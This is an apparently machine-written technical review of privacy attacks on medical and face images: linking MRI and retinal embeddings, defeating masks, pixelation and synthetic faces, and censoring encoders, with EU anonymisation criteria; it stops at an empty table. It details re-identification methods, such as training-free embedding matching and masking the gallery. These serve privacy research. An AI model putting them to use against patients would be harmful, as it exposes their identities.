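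Removing near-duplicates made almost no difference. Rank-1 accuracy stayed at 99.7% in the Rotterdam Study. In two collections not used to train the encoder, it fell from 97.5% to 97.2% (UK Biobank) and from 98.3% to 97.6% (AREDS, an American study of eye disease). The galleries contained about 4,300 to 8,500 eyes. Image quality mattered more. In UK Biobank, rank-1 accuracy was 99.9% for the better half of the images and 93.5% for the worse half.

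A retina therefore stays recognisable between visits, and an attack can succeed without near-duplicates. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained their encoder for recognition, while the dispute is about encoders without such training. Their figures may also be somewhat high for everyday data, because before the test, experts reviewed the images that the encoder had flagged as inconsistent, and the researchers removed those with a wrong label or no visible anatomy.

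### Linking brain scans through general-purpose encoders

Bajar and colleagues tested encoders that were not trained for recognition, and chose scans that were further apart in time. Their attacker has a hospital's embeddings, without names, and can run other scans through the same public encoder. For linkage, some of these scans may come from the hospital's own patients, for example those who also visited another clinic.

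The researchers used two collections of brain MRI scans from people with and without Alzheimer's disease. OASIS-2 has 150 people with up to five scans each, taken at least a year apart. MIRIAD has 69 people with up to twelve scans each, taken from two weeks to two years apart. To remove the most obvious near-duplicates, they left out 185 MIRIAD scans that repeated another scan from the same session.

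None of the five encoders had learned to recognise patients, and the researchers left all of them unchanged:

- AnatCL learned from brain scans to give similar embeddings to people of similar age and brain anatomy.
- 3D-Neuro-SimCLR and Brain-MRI-SSL learned from brain scans by contrastive learning.
- DINO-ViT learned from ordinary photographs without labels.
- SAM-Med3D learned to outline organs in many kinds of medical scan.

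The attack itself needs no training. For two embeddings with components eₖ and e′ₖ, it calculates

S(e, e′) = 1 / (1 + Σₖ |eₖ − e′ₖ| / (|eₖ| + |e′ₖ|)).

The sum is the Canberra distance. It divides each difference by the size of the two numbers being compared, so a few large components can't dominate. Each scan served in turn as the query, and every other scan in the same collection formed the gallery. The attack succeeded if the most similar scan came from the same person.

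To infer sex, the researchers instead trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and tested it on people who were not in its training data. The table shows the results for both attacks, using balanced accuracy as the measure for sex.

| Representation | OASIS-2: linkability | OASIS-2: rank-1 | OASIS-2: sex | MIRIAD: linkability | MIRIAD: rank-1 | MIRIAD: sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
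| AnatCL | 0.93 | 92.1% | 67.7% | 0.97 | 99.4% | 69.5% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR | 0.66 | 66.5% | 70.1% | 0.79 | 97.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL | 0.56 | 57.6% | 90.9% | 0.85 | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| DINO-ViT | 0.78 | 82.4% | 78.9% | 0.88 | 97.5% | 87.2% |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.26 | 13.9% | 86.3% | 0.51 | 77.5% | 88.5% |
| 15 anatomical measurements | 0.81 | 75.0% | not tested | 0.98 | 99.9% | not tested |
| Random guess | – | 0.68% | 50% | – | 1.45% | 50% |

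Some of the MIRIAD figures in the text of Bajar and colleagues' paper are higher than those in its two results tables, which agree with each other. For SAM-Med3D, for example, the text gives 89.6% and the tables give 77.5%.

Even the lowest rank-1 accuracy, 13.9%, is about 20 times the rate expected from guessing. Contrastive learning trained two of the encoders to distinguish scans rather than patients, so it could push apart the embeddings of two scans of the same person. The embeddings still linked scans of the same patient, presumably because the details that distinguish one brain scan from another include anatomy that stays the same for years.

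The ranking of the encoders depends on the risk. AnatCL was the most dangerous for linkage and the least revealing about sex. A hospital that replaced it with SAM-Med3D would cut rank-1 linkage accuracy on OASIS-2 from 92.1% to 13.9%, but the accuracy of inferring sex would rise from 67.7% to 86.3%. All of these rates are lower bounds.

The baseline used 15 measurements from FreeSurfer, a program that measures structures in brain scans. On MIRIAD, the baseline linked patients more often than any encoder did, and on OASIS-2 only AnatCL and DINO-ViT did better. The three anatomical descriptors that guided AnatCL's training gave nearly the same results as AnatCL when used on their own. These results suggest that much of the linkage comes from ordinary brain anatomy. Unlike a match based on near-duplicates, a match based on anatomy would still work for an attacker with a scan from another year.

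No similar test shows how well a plain comparison of pixels would have worked, so part of Engelmann and colleagues' objection remains unanswered. DINO-ViT comes closest to such a test because it was trained without medical images. It linked more patients on OASIS-2 than two of the three encoders trained on brain scans, so the attack hardly depends on training the encoder on medical images.

Part of the gap between the two collections comes from the number of scans per person, because with more references, at least one is likely to resemble the query closely. When Bajar and colleagues limited each person in MIRIAD to between two and five scans, SAM-Med3D's rank-1 accuracy fell from 77.5% to 59.1%, but AnatCL's fell only from 99.4% to 99.0%. Linkability hardly changed for any encoder, because it depends on pairs of scans rather than the best match in a gallery. MIRIAD also has fewer people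 and shorter intervals between scans, which makes matching easier.

The attacks on both collections were still easier than the one in the threat model. Every query had a match in the gallery, the gallery had at most 150 people, and the references came from the same study as the query rather than from another clinic. The results show that the embeddings contain stable information about individuals, but they don't give the success rate for an open search through a city's patients.

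### From a match to an identifiable person

Linkage and re-identification use the same matching step but differ in what the attacker knows about the reference. If a clinic employee matches a named brain scan to an embedding from a research dataset, the employee learns whose embedding it is and anything released with it, such as a diagnosis. With an unnamed scan, the employee would learn only that the two records come from the same person. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* calls this weaker result "pseudo-reidentification" and applies the term to retinal images. It also argues that ageing and disease make the retina an unreliable identifier, but Vargas Quiros and colleagues' results over decades of follow-up weaken that argument.

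Named photographs of faces are easy to find online, but hospitals hold most named brain scans. AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes* reports on a commentary by Rui Santos and colleagues, who consider linkage unlikely without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data. The need for auxiliary data is an obstacle, but a smaller one for an employee of another clinic, who may have access to named scans, than for a stranger.

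US health privacy law lets a hospital treat data as de-identified after removing 18 categories of identifiers, if it has no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, argue that evidence of linkage through a model could cast doubt on whether a hospital meets this condition, though how the law would apply is uncertain.

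The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, does not cover anonymous data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) explains how to test for anonymity in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July 2026. The public consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB does not appear to have published a final version since, so the details may still change.

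Under the draft, identifying people means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, even without knowing their names. For example, an advertising company that follows a pseudonym across websites has identified the user behind it. Linking unnamed records can therefore count as identification if it lets someone single out a person.

Data that meet all three of the draft's criteria count as anonymous. Embeddings would have trouble with each of them:

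- **No record isolation** requires that no combination of values is unique to one person. An embedding with hundreds of precise numbers will almost always be unique.
- **No linkage** is likely to hold for information that nobody has recorded elsewhere and that isn't correlated with similar records of the same person. A patient with a second brain scan fails this description, and rank-1 accuracy measures how easily an attacker could exploit that.
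- **No inference** rules out conclusions about an identifiable person that affect the person's rights or interests, rely on the released data and could not come from general knowledge. The last condition resembles a comparison with imputation. The draft suggests checking whether the inference still works after removing that person's record. An attack that reads sex from someone's own embedding would have nothing left to work on.

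Failing a criterion doesn't automatically make the data personal. If records can be linked, the data holder tests the combined information against the criteria again. The same dataset can also be personal data for one party and anonymous for another (Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). Embeddings might be personal data for a clinic with named scans of the same patients, but anonymous for a university that has no such scans and no realistic way to get them. If the university is likely to pass the embeddings on to such a clinic, they become personal data for the university too.

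The EDPB draft also cautions data holders against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, because motives are hard to prove and can change, and because identification can happen by accident. Santos and colleagues, by contrast, find the need for deliberate intent reassuring.

A low average match rate is also not enough to show that a dataset is anonymous. The risk must be insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack counts as effective even if it succeeds against only one person. However, the attacker must have enough confidence in that particular result. The draft does not count it as a violation if an attack infers one employee's salary correctly but the attacker can't tell which employee it is. SAM-Med3D's rank-1 accuracy of 13.9% on OASIS-2 is therefore reassuring only if the correct matches look no more convincing than the wrong ones. To find out, a researcher would have to run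 an open search with a strict threshold and check how many of the matches that pass it are right.

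## How much masking an image hides

Unlike replacing a scan with an embedding, masking keeps the picture and alters part of it, so an attacker can search everything the mask leaves behind. In *Face De-Identification*, Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) survey 112 methods of hiding who appears in an image and sort them by where the change happens: on the person (for instance, with patterned glasses), in the camera's optics or sensor, or in the recorded file. Changes to the file are the most widely used and, according to the survey, the most vulnerable to re-identification. Sorting these digital masks by what information they leave in the image is more useful to an attacker.

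| Kind of mask | What happens to the face | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|---|
| Covered region | One colour replaces every pixel | Hair, neck, clothes, background, and the shape of the cover |
| Blur or mosaic | Local averages replace fine detail | A coarse version of the face |
| Learned pixel selection | A network keeps only pixels that help to predict y | Those pixels and the pattern they form |
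| Synthetic replacement face | A generator paints a different face | The surroundings, and any pose, expression or shape that the generator copies |

### What a cover leaves visible

An attacker may still be able to infer sensitive attributes from the parts of a picture that a solid cover leaves visible. GPT-4V could usually infer personal attributes from photographs that showed no part of a person, so even covering the whole body would not have prevented those inferences.

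A small mask also leaves much of the face visible. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) describes earlier work by Newton and colleagues, who obscured a rectangle over the eyes and the top of the nose and still recognised 99% of the faces. It also describes work by Oh and colleagues, who identified people in social media pictures from their bodies and the context, even though their faces were obscured. Clothes help an attacker mainly to link pictures from the same day, while hair and build can link pictures taken further apart.

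The cover itself can reveal information. The attacker can see which pixels the cover replaced, and so knows the grid M that marks them. A rectangular cover reveals only the position and size of the face. A cover that follows the edge of the face also traces the jaw, and a beard or headscarf may change the cover's outline. A data holder can check whether the cover reveals a sensitive attribute by running the attack on M alone.

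Masking also protects only the faces that the software detects. *FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) tested seven ways of obscuring faces on collections with equal numbers of people from different racial groups. One of them, a face generator called CIAGAN, produced no result for 15% of the photographs because its detector failed, disproportionately often for Asian women and Black men. If a company releases those photographs anyway, the people in them have no protection, and testing an attack only on successfully masked photographs will not reveal this.

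### Recognising people in blurred and pixelated photographs

A mosaic, also called pixelation, divides the region into squares and fills each with its average colour. On a face 224 pixels wide and high, squares of 16 × 16 pixels leave a 14 × 14 grid. People find the result hard to recognise, but it still contains 196 average colours, and telling 530 people apart takes only about nine bits of information (log₂ 530 ≈ 9.05).

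McPherson and colleagues showed in 2016 that neural networks could use what remains. Their attacker was an informed one, with labelled photographs of everyone who might appear in the masked pictures. For each kind of mask, the researchers did the following:

1. They applied the mask to a whole collection of labelled photographs.
2. They split the masked photographs into a training set and a test set.
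3. They trained a convolutional network from scratch to name the person in each masked photograph.
4. They trained the same kind of network on the unmasked photographs, to get a raw-data baseline.

The larger collection, FaceScrub, had 66,033 usable photographs of 530 celebrities, and the researchers held back ten photographs of each person for testing. The smaller one, from AT&T, had ten photographs of each of 40 people, with two per person held back for testing. The masks covered the entire picture, so the network couldn't rely on unmasked hair or clothes.

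The researchers also tested YouTube's automatic face blurring without knowing how it worked. They turned the AT&T photographs into videos, uploaded them, switched on the blurring and downloaded the results. They also tested P3, a photo-sharing system that splits a JPEG file into a public part and a small encrypted part. JPEG represents each block of 8 × 8 pixels with 64 numbers. P3 encrypts the number for the block's average brightness and any others above a threshold, so a lower threshold hides more. The table shows how often the networks identified the right person.

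| Protection | FaceScrub, 530 people | AT&T, 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.49% | 95.00% |
| Mosaic, 2 × 2 pixels | 71.53% | 95.00% |
| Mosaic, 4 × 4 pixels | 69.91% | 96.25% |
| Mosaic, 8 × 8 pixels | 65.25% | 95.00% |
| Mosaic, 16 × 16 pixels | 57.56% | 96.25% |
| YouTube blur | not tested | 57.75% |
| P3, threshold 20 | 40.02% | 97.50% |
| P3, threshold 10 | 31.21% | 93.75% |
| P3, threshold 1 | 17.42% | 83.75% |
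| Random guess | 0.19% | 2.50% |

Each person had the same number of test photographs, so the majority baseline equals random guessing. On FaceScrub, the attack kept about three quarters of its advantage over guessing under the coarsest mosaic, with R = (57.56 − 0.19) / (75.49 − 0.19) = 0.76. Under P3 at its strictest setting, R was 0.23. Under the YouTube blur on the AT&T photographs, R was 0.60, although the researchers were "at a complete loss" when they tried to recognise the blurred faces themselves.

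The AT&T figures are imprecise because there were only 80 test photographs. One photograph changes the result by 1.25 points, the whole difference between no mask and the coarsest mosaic. The blur test used five video frames of each photograph. Counting each set of five frames as one case gives a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 69%, still far above 2.5%.

P3's designers concluded that it protected privacy because existing software couldn't find or recognise faces in the public images, but the software had been trained only on ordinary photographs.

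How much pixelation hides depends on the size of the squares relative to the face. McPherson and colleagues cite a newspaper photograph of a police raid in which the officers' faces are covered with squares of about 12 × 12 pixels, smaller than the 16 × 16 squares their network could handle. But if a face in that photograph were only 60 pixels wide, it would be five squares across, compared with 14 in the network's test images. Even very coarse images can reveal some information. When the researchers reduced 32 × 32 pixel images of handwritten digits to four grey squares, the network identified the right digit 52.13% of the time, compared with 98.71% for the originals and 10% for guessing. However, ten digits are much easier to tell apart than hundreds of people.

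The attack also needed about 115 training photographs of each celebrity. A social network that wants to know which of its users appear in a picture could have that much data, but a stranger with one photograph of a suspect would not. The celebrity photographs came from online articles, so the random split may have put nearly identical pictures in both the training and test sets, which would inflate the results for both raw and masked photographs.

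### How much of the attack adapts to the mask

FairDeFace includes a newer test of a similar mosaic, with a very different result. The photographs were 224 × 224 pixels and the mosaic setting was 1/16, which would again leave 14 × 14 squares. The attacker masked known photographs in the same way and used ArcFace, the face recognition encoder mentioned earlier, to turn each one into an embedding. The attacker then trained a support vector machine, a fairly simple classifier, to sort the embeddings by person, rather than training a whole network on the photographs. The attack identified the right person in 83% of unmasked photographs but only 1% of pixelated ones. When the attacker knew each person's race and sex, which narrowed the choice to 100 people, the rates were 85% and 4%.

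In the second case, the mosaic seems to have left only 4% of the attack's advantage over guessing, whereas McPherson and colleagues' coarsest mosaic left 76%, even though the newer attack was better on raw photographs. The difference in what the mosaics left is probably because ArcFace had learned to represent sharp faces. If its embedding of a mosaic omits the differences between people, no classifier trained on that embedding can recover them. McPherson and colleagues retrained every layer, so their network could learn to use the coarse squares directly.

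The amount of data may also explain part of the gap. The newer collections had at most 25 photographs of each person, and the attacker trained on 80% of them. Training a complete network on the same photographs would show which explanation matters more. Without that test, the low rates are good evidence about releasing ArcFace embeddings computed from pixelated faces, but weak evidence about releasing the pixelated faces themselves, because anyone who receives the pictures can choose any encoder.

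Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues also ran an uninformed test, in which they used ArcFace with a fixed threshold to test whether a protected photograph and the original matched as the same person. The table shows their figures converted into attack success rates. The last column gives the rates for an attacker who knows each person's race and sex.

| Protection | Fixed matcher accepts the true pair | Trained classifier names the person |
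|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 85% |
| Mosaic | 7% | 4% |
| DP-Snow: grey replaces a share of the pixels | 42% | 27% |
| K-Same: average of several similar faces | 58% | 7% |
| CIAGAN: synthetic face | 60.6% | 3% |
| DeepPrivacy: synthetic face | 30.5% | 6% |
| DeepPrivacy2: synthetic face | 24% | 6% |

The two columns don't measure how much adapting to the mask helps or hurts an attack, because the tasks also differed. The matcher's task was easier because it received the original of the protected photograph and only had to answer yes or no. The classifier had to choose among 100 people using other photographs of them.

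### A mask that learns which pixels to keep

Covering a face hides the same region whatever the recipient needs to know. Gupta, Jaiswal and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mask Generation for Preserving Visual Privacy*, instead train a network to find the pixels that matter for the task label, such as hair colour, and to remove the others. The method needs no labels for the sensitive attribute. It works as follows:

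1. A network called the masker gives each pixel of x a score between 0 and 1. Call the grid of scores q.
2. The program keeps the K% of pixels with the highest scores and sets the other scores to 0. Call this second grid q_K. The data holder chooses K, for example 25%.
3. The two grids split the picture into a part to release, m(x) = q_K ⊙ x, and a part to withhold, r(x) = (q − q_K) ⊙ x.
4. A classifier called the predictor receives m(x) and predicts y. Training changes both the predictor and the masker to reduce the loss −log p(y | m(x)).
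5. The same classifier then receives r(x). This time training changes only the masker, to make the classifier's answer as close as possible to a uniform guess. With C possible labels, the loss is −(1/C) Σ log p(c | r(x)), where the sum runs over all labels c.

Training runs the fourth step three times for each run of the fifth. By the end, only the released pixels should predict hair colour.

Neither loss includes a term for identity. Privacy depends on how much information the released pixels contain about s, but the fifth step removes information about y from the withheld pixels. This can help privacy indirectly, because K limits the number of released pixels, and releasing hair leaves fewer for the eyes and mouth. But a distinctive hairstyle can also identify a person, and neither loss trains the masker to hide it.

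Gupta and colleagues tested the method on hair colour in CelebA photographs and on three facial expressions (neutral, happy and surprised) in a second collection. They measured privacy by "face similarity", which compares the masked picture with the original using FaceNet, a face recognition encoder they did not retrain.

| Version of the picture | Hair colour: similarity | Hair colour: accuracy | Expression: similarity | Expression: accuracy |
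|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 89.01% | 1.00 | 92.49% |
| Centre blacked out | 0.36 | 78.89% | 0.16 | 81.34% |
| Centre blurred | 0.72 | 85.86% | 0.35 | 87.78% |
| CIAGAN replacement face | 0.31 | 85.57% | 0.19 | 87.79% |
| Learned mask without step 5 | 0.47 | 86.73% | 0.48 | 89.81% |
| Learned mask | 0.35 | 85.59% | 0.20 | 88.64% |

For hair colour, the learned mask made the images about as dissimilar from the originals as a black box did, but it lowered task accuracy by only 3.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the box. The box's large effect is odd, since a box over the centre of the face leaves most of the hair visible. If the hair-colour classifier was trained only on complete faces, it may have made more errors because the box was unlike anything in its training data. A classifier trained on covered faces would then do better, and the comparison would exaggerate the learned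 mask's advantage.

### Why similarity to the original is not an attack success rate

Let F(x) be FaceNet's embedding of a photograph. Face similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings,

cos(F(x), F(m(x))) = F(x) · F(m(x)) / (‖F(x)‖ ‖F(m(x))‖),

averaged over the test photographs. It is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

An average of 0.35 sounds low, but whether it protects anyone depends on how similar a masked photograph is to pictures of other people. Take two customers, Anna and Ben, and let FaceNet produce only four numbers per photograph:

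| Customer | Uncovered photograph | Masked, first case | Masked, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.35, 0, 0.94, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.35, 0.94, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In the first case, each masked photograph has a similarity of 0.35 to its own original and 0 to the other customer's. The average similarity to the original is the same as for the learned mask, but even an attacker who ignores the mask and picks the most similar original is right every time. The large third number is the same for both customers, so it reflects the mask rather than the person.

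In the second case, every masked photograph has a similarity of 0 to every original. Measured with FaceNet, the protection looks perfect, and an uninformed attacker can only guess. An informed attacker masks known photographs of Anna and Ben, runs them through the same FaceNet and sees that Anna's vectors have a 1 in third place and Ben's have a 1 in fourth. This attacker still recognises both customers every time.

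Real embeddings are messier, and the learned mask may well hide more than this example does. Gupta and colleagues define the privacy task as identifying the person, but they didn't train a classifier to identify people in either the masked or the original photographs.

The same measure is still in use. *Face anonymization preserving facial expressions and photometric realism* (Celona, Bianco and Schettini, 2026) compares nine generators of replacement faces by the cosine similarity between the replacement and the original under two versions of FaceNet. With one version, the averages ranged from 0.03 for RiDDLE to 0.48 for FALCO. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.18, so some replacement faces were much closer to the originals than average. These numbers can show that a generator has failed against ordinary face recognition software, but not that it will withstand an attacker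 who trains on its output.

Wei and colleagues' survey sets a stricter standard, requiring that the probability of matching an altered face to the right person be close to zero for any recogniser, including one trained on altered faces. Wei and colleagues explain that many methods use a pretrained face recognition model, most often ArcFace, as a check during training. If a method has learned to defeat ArcFace, passing a test with ArcFace is little evidence that it protects against other attackers.

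### Replacement faces

For some replacement faces, how the generator works is better evidence of how much is hidden than a similarity score. DeepPrivacy deletes the face, and its generator creates a new one using only the rest of the picture and the positions of seven points on the ears, eyes, nose and shoulders. Anyone with the covered picture and those points could run the generator too, so no attack using the new face can infer more about s than an ideal attacker could from the covered picture and the points. This limit doesn't show how much the hair, clothes and background reveal.

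Celona and colleagues changed DeepPrivacy to keep more of the original face. Their version uses 68 facial points instead of seven, then copies the lighting and average skin colour from the real face. The share of faces on which a classifier recognised the same expression rose from 53.29% to 75.00%. FaceNet similarity rose only from 0.19 to 0.21 with one version of FaceNet and stayed at 0.22 with the other. But the 68 points describe the shape of the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, which may differ between people in ways that FaceNet doesn't detect in a synthetic face. By the earlier argument, the new face can reveal no more than the covered picture, 68 points, lighting and skin colour reveal together, which is a much weaker guarantee than for the original DeepPrivacy.

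Copying these features also matters when s is not identity. Researchers usually count preserving age, sex or skin colour as a benefit because it keeps the pictures useful, but it exposes a customer who wants to hide her race. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues ran an attribute classifier on original and replacement faces and counted how often its predictions matched. For gender, they matched on 84% of DeepPrivacy2's faces and 77% of CIAGAN's. For race, with six categories, they matched on about half. An informed attacker could do better, because the classifier had not been trained on replacement faces and didn't use clues elsewhere in the picture.

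### The dispute over a digital mask for patients

Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *A digital mask to safeguard patient privacy*, developed a mask for videos of patients with eye diseases. Doctors need to see how the eyes and eyelids move, so covering or blurring them would make the videos useless. The software turns each video into a moving three-dimensional model:

1. Neural networks find landmarks on the face, eyelids and irises in each frame.
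2. The program adjusts a general model of the human face until its points line up with the landmarks. One list of numbers describes the shape of the patient's face and another describes its expression.
3. It fits more detailed models to the eyelids and eyeballs in the same way.
4. It releases the resulting three-dimensional surface instead of the video.

Doctors' diagnoses from the masks agreed closely with their diagnoses from the original videos. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was at least 0.845 for squint, drooping eyelids and involuntary eye movements.

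Yang and colleagues took two frames from each of 405 patients' videos. They masked one frame from each pair and used three face recognition systems to search for its match among the unmasked frames. All three systems had a rank-1 accuracy below 2%. In a separate test, people saw a mask and had to pick the original from five faces or choose "other". They were right 27.3% of the time, compared with 91.3% for cropped photographs and about 17% for guessing among the six options. The researchers concluded that the mask could irreversibly erase identifiable features.

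*Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (Meeus, Jain and de Montjoye, 2023) objected that the attacker in this test compares a mask with ordinary faces. An attacker with the masking software would first mask the gallery faces and then compare masks with masks. The published code was not enough to run the original mask, so Meeus and colleagues used a similar face model, FLAME, with 555 people from a public collection of YouTube videos. They used ArcFace as the matcher in both of their tests.

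| Test | People in the gallery | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mask against faces (Yang and colleagues) | 405 | 0.5% |
| Mask against faces (Meeus and colleagues) | 555 | 0.7% |
| Mask against masks (Meeus and colleagues) | 555 | 52% |

This experiment changed only the gallery and kept the people, the matcher and the task the same, a comparison that FairDeFace lacks. The attacker did not have to train anything. The likely explanation is that the shape of the face survives the masking, while ArcFace can't match a bare surface to a photograph with skin and hair. Meeus and colleagues call their result a lower bound because their masks lacked the detailed eyes and eyelids that the real masks include, and ArcFace had not been trained on masks.

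In *Reply to: Concerns about using a digital mask to safeguard patient privacy* (2023), Yang and colleagues objected that the YouTube videos did not come from clinics. They also argued that each hospital could keep its face model private, so an attacker would have to compare masks made with different models. Their third objection was that Meeus and colleagues had made both masks from the same video, whereas a real attacker would lack the patient's clinical video and have to use another.

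The last objection is the most serious. Two frames of one video share the camera and possibly the pose and expression, so 52% may be too high for an attacker who starts from a holiday photograph. But Yang and colleagues' test also took both frames from the same video, and its rate was still only 0.5%. The objection therefore affects the estimated size of the risk, but it doesn't make the original test evidence of safety.

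Keeping the face model private might help, though the reply gives no measurements. Different models still have to fit the same nose and jaw, and an attacker who had masks of the same people from two models could learn to translate between them. Meeus and colleagues argue that protection shouldn't depend on keeping an algorithm secret forever. The reply also gives no reason why patients' faces in a clinical setting would be harder to match than those of people on YouTube.

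Yang and colleagues also expected a lower success rate in larger databases, which is right for any ranked search. They said their aim was to reduce the risk rather than remove it, which is more modest than the claim in their original paper. They also said they were running more systematic tests of masks against masks. A mask that defeats ordinary face recognition software reduces the risk from casual searches, but it doesn't make the videos anonymous.

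Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Facial Privacy Protection for Ocular Diagnosis*, agreed with Meeus and colleagues that the digital mask left a risk. They proposed blending the patient's own eye region into a synthetic face instead. In tests on photographs of 500 people, they reported rank-1 accuracies between 0 and 0.04, depending on the pose. However, these tests had the same gap as the earlier ones, because they compared the blended faces with the original photographs. An informed attacker would also blend the gallery photographs into synthetic faces, and could then compare the real eyes in both sets of images. Yang and colleagues' first paper describes the area around the eyes as one of the most distinctive parts of a face.

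### Brain scans without faces

A head scan can also show a face, because software can reconstruct the skin surface from it. Bajar and colleagues describe earlier research that matched such reconstructions to public photographs. Hospitals and research projects therefore "deface" scans before sharing them. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) distinguishes skull-stripping, which removes everything except the brain, from tools that remove or blur only the face. Two large platforms for brain data, the Human Connectome Project and OpenNeuro, require defacing.

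An attacker might try to restore the face. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls of defacing whole-head MRI* that diffusion models can fill in a defaced scan with a realistic face that closely resembles the original. A generator can also produce a realistic face that belongs to nobody, so the attacker needs one that resembles the patient more than it resembles other people. Matching the restored faces to a gallery would measure this.

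Two scans of the same person can be linked without the face. Bajar and colleagues cite a 2026 study, also with Bajar as first author, that compared brain features after four defacing methods and still matched people 66% to 73% of the time. Defacing is designed to leave the brain intact for research, so it removes little of what this attack uses. Comparing these results with the match rate on complete scans would show how much defacing reduced matching, if at all.

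Brain scans of the same person can still be linked after skull-stripping. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) did this across datasets by applying standard preprocessing and comparing the images directly, without training a model. An attacker therefore needs only another scan of the same person, not an encoder or labelled examples.

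The main obstacle to identifying someone by matching their brain scan is finding another scan of them that is linked to their name. *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data* (2026) rated 34 types of commonly shared brain imaging data. The experts classified only unaltered structural MRI and CT scans as identifiable, another 20 types as distinctive, and 13 as unlikely to lead to re-identification. They judged the risk of identification through linkage to be very low for people without noticeable abnormalities of the skull or brain, because few public collections connect brain scans to names.

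The consensus is compatible with the matching rates of 66% to 73%, because those rates apply when the attacker already has a suitable gallery, and the experts estimated how likely an attacker is to have one. Defacing does remove the easiest way to identify someone, which is to match their face to a photograph.

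## Training a model to hide an attribute

Unlike the learned pixel mask, censoring needs labels for the sensitive attribute. The data holder trains the encoder on images with known values of both y and s, and penalises it when its representations reveal s. If censoring works, the hair-colour app sends numbers that can be used to predict hair colour but not race.

The data holder has to choose in advance which attributes to hide. Song and Shmatikov point out that all the methods they knew of need both a list of these attributes and training images in which they vary. Censoring could not have hidden race in their gender classifiers trained on faces of a single race, because a training set with only one value of s has no examples of the differences to remove.

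### A contest with a simulated attacker

The best-known form of censoring is adversarial training, in which networks with opposed goals train together. It uses three networks. The encoder E turns an image x into a representation e, the task classifier C predicts y from e, and a simulated attacker D predicts s from e. Write C(y | e) and D(s | e) for the probabilities that C and D give to the true values. Training looks for

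min over E and C, max over D, of the average of [γ log D(s | E(x)) − log C(y | E(x))].

The average runs over the training images, and γ is a weight that the data holder chooses. One round of training works like this:

1. The encoder computes e for a batch of photographs with known hair colour and race.
2. The program holds the encoder fixed and adjusts D to predict race better from these representations.
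3. The program holds D fixed and adjusts E and C to reduce −log C(y | e) + γ log D(s | e). The encoder changes so that C can still predict hair colour but D does worse on race.

The program repeats these steps with new batches. When training ends, the data holder discards D and uses E.

A larger weight γ lets the encoder lose more task accuracy in exchange for privacy. Suppose C initially gives a customer's true hair colour a probability of 90%, and a change to the encoder would lower D's probability for the customer's true race from 80% to 25%. With γ = 1, the change reduces the total loss as long as C's probability stays above 28%. With γ = 0.1, C's probability has to stay above 80%.

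This objective rewards the encoder more for making D confidently wrong than for making it unsure, because the term γ log D(s | e) has no lower limit. If D is always wrong about a yes-or-no attribute, anyone can recover the attribute by reversing D's answers. *Interpreting Disparate Privacy-Utility Tradeoff in Adversarial Learning via Attribute Correlation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore also rewards the encoder for raising the entropy of D's predictions.

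### Limiting the information directly

If the attacker D were ideal, adversarial training would minimise the mutual information I(s; e). The best possible D assigns the true s an average log-probability of −H(s | e), which equals I(s; e) − H(s). The encoder can't change H(s), so lowering this average lowers I(s; e). A real D gives only a lower bound on I(s; e), and adversarial training lowers only that bound.

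The information-theoretic alternative starts from mutual information itself. It maximises

I(e; y) − κ I(e; x) − λ I(e; s),

where κ and λ are weights. The first term rewards information about the task label. The second penalises any information about the image, whether or not it concerns s, and the third penalises information about s in particular.

Nobody can calculate these terms exactly for real images, so Song and Shmatikov used an approximation that Moyer and colleagues published in 2018. It relies on the fact that

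I(e; s) = I(e; x) − I(e; x | s),

which holds because the encoder sees only x. To reduce what e reveals about s, the encoder can therefore keep less of the image overall, while making sure that what it keeps is something other than s. In practice, the encoder outputs a bell curve for each number in e and draws the number at random. A decoder then tries to rebuild x from e and s together. Training maximises the average of

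log p(y | e) − (κ + λ) KL(q(e | x) ‖ q(e)) + λ log p(x | e, s).

The KL term measures how far the distribution of e for one image lies from its distribution over all images, so it penalizes every detail of the image that e keeps. Because the decoder already receives s, including s in e would increase the penalty without helping the decoder. Song and Shmatikov's paper prints the last term with a minus sign, but the derivation gives a plus.

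This approach minimizes an upper bound on I(e; s), which is safer in principle than minimizing a lower bound. But the bound also depends on the entropy of images with a given s, which nobody knows, so a data holder can't tell how close the leakage is to zero.

*Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) also combines three mutual-information goals, but one is resistance to adversarial examples. Its method needs no task label. Its analysis finds an inherent trade-off between resistance to adversarial examples and attribute privacy.

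### What censoring removed in early tests

Song and Shmatikov applied both methods to the small image encoders in which they had found overlearning. They used γ = 1 for adversarial training, and κ = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for the information-theoretic method. They then trained a new attack classifier on each finished encoder's output. The last column shows R, the share of the attack's advantage over the majority baseline that remained.

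| Task and sensitive attribute | Censoring | Task accuracy | Attack success rate | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
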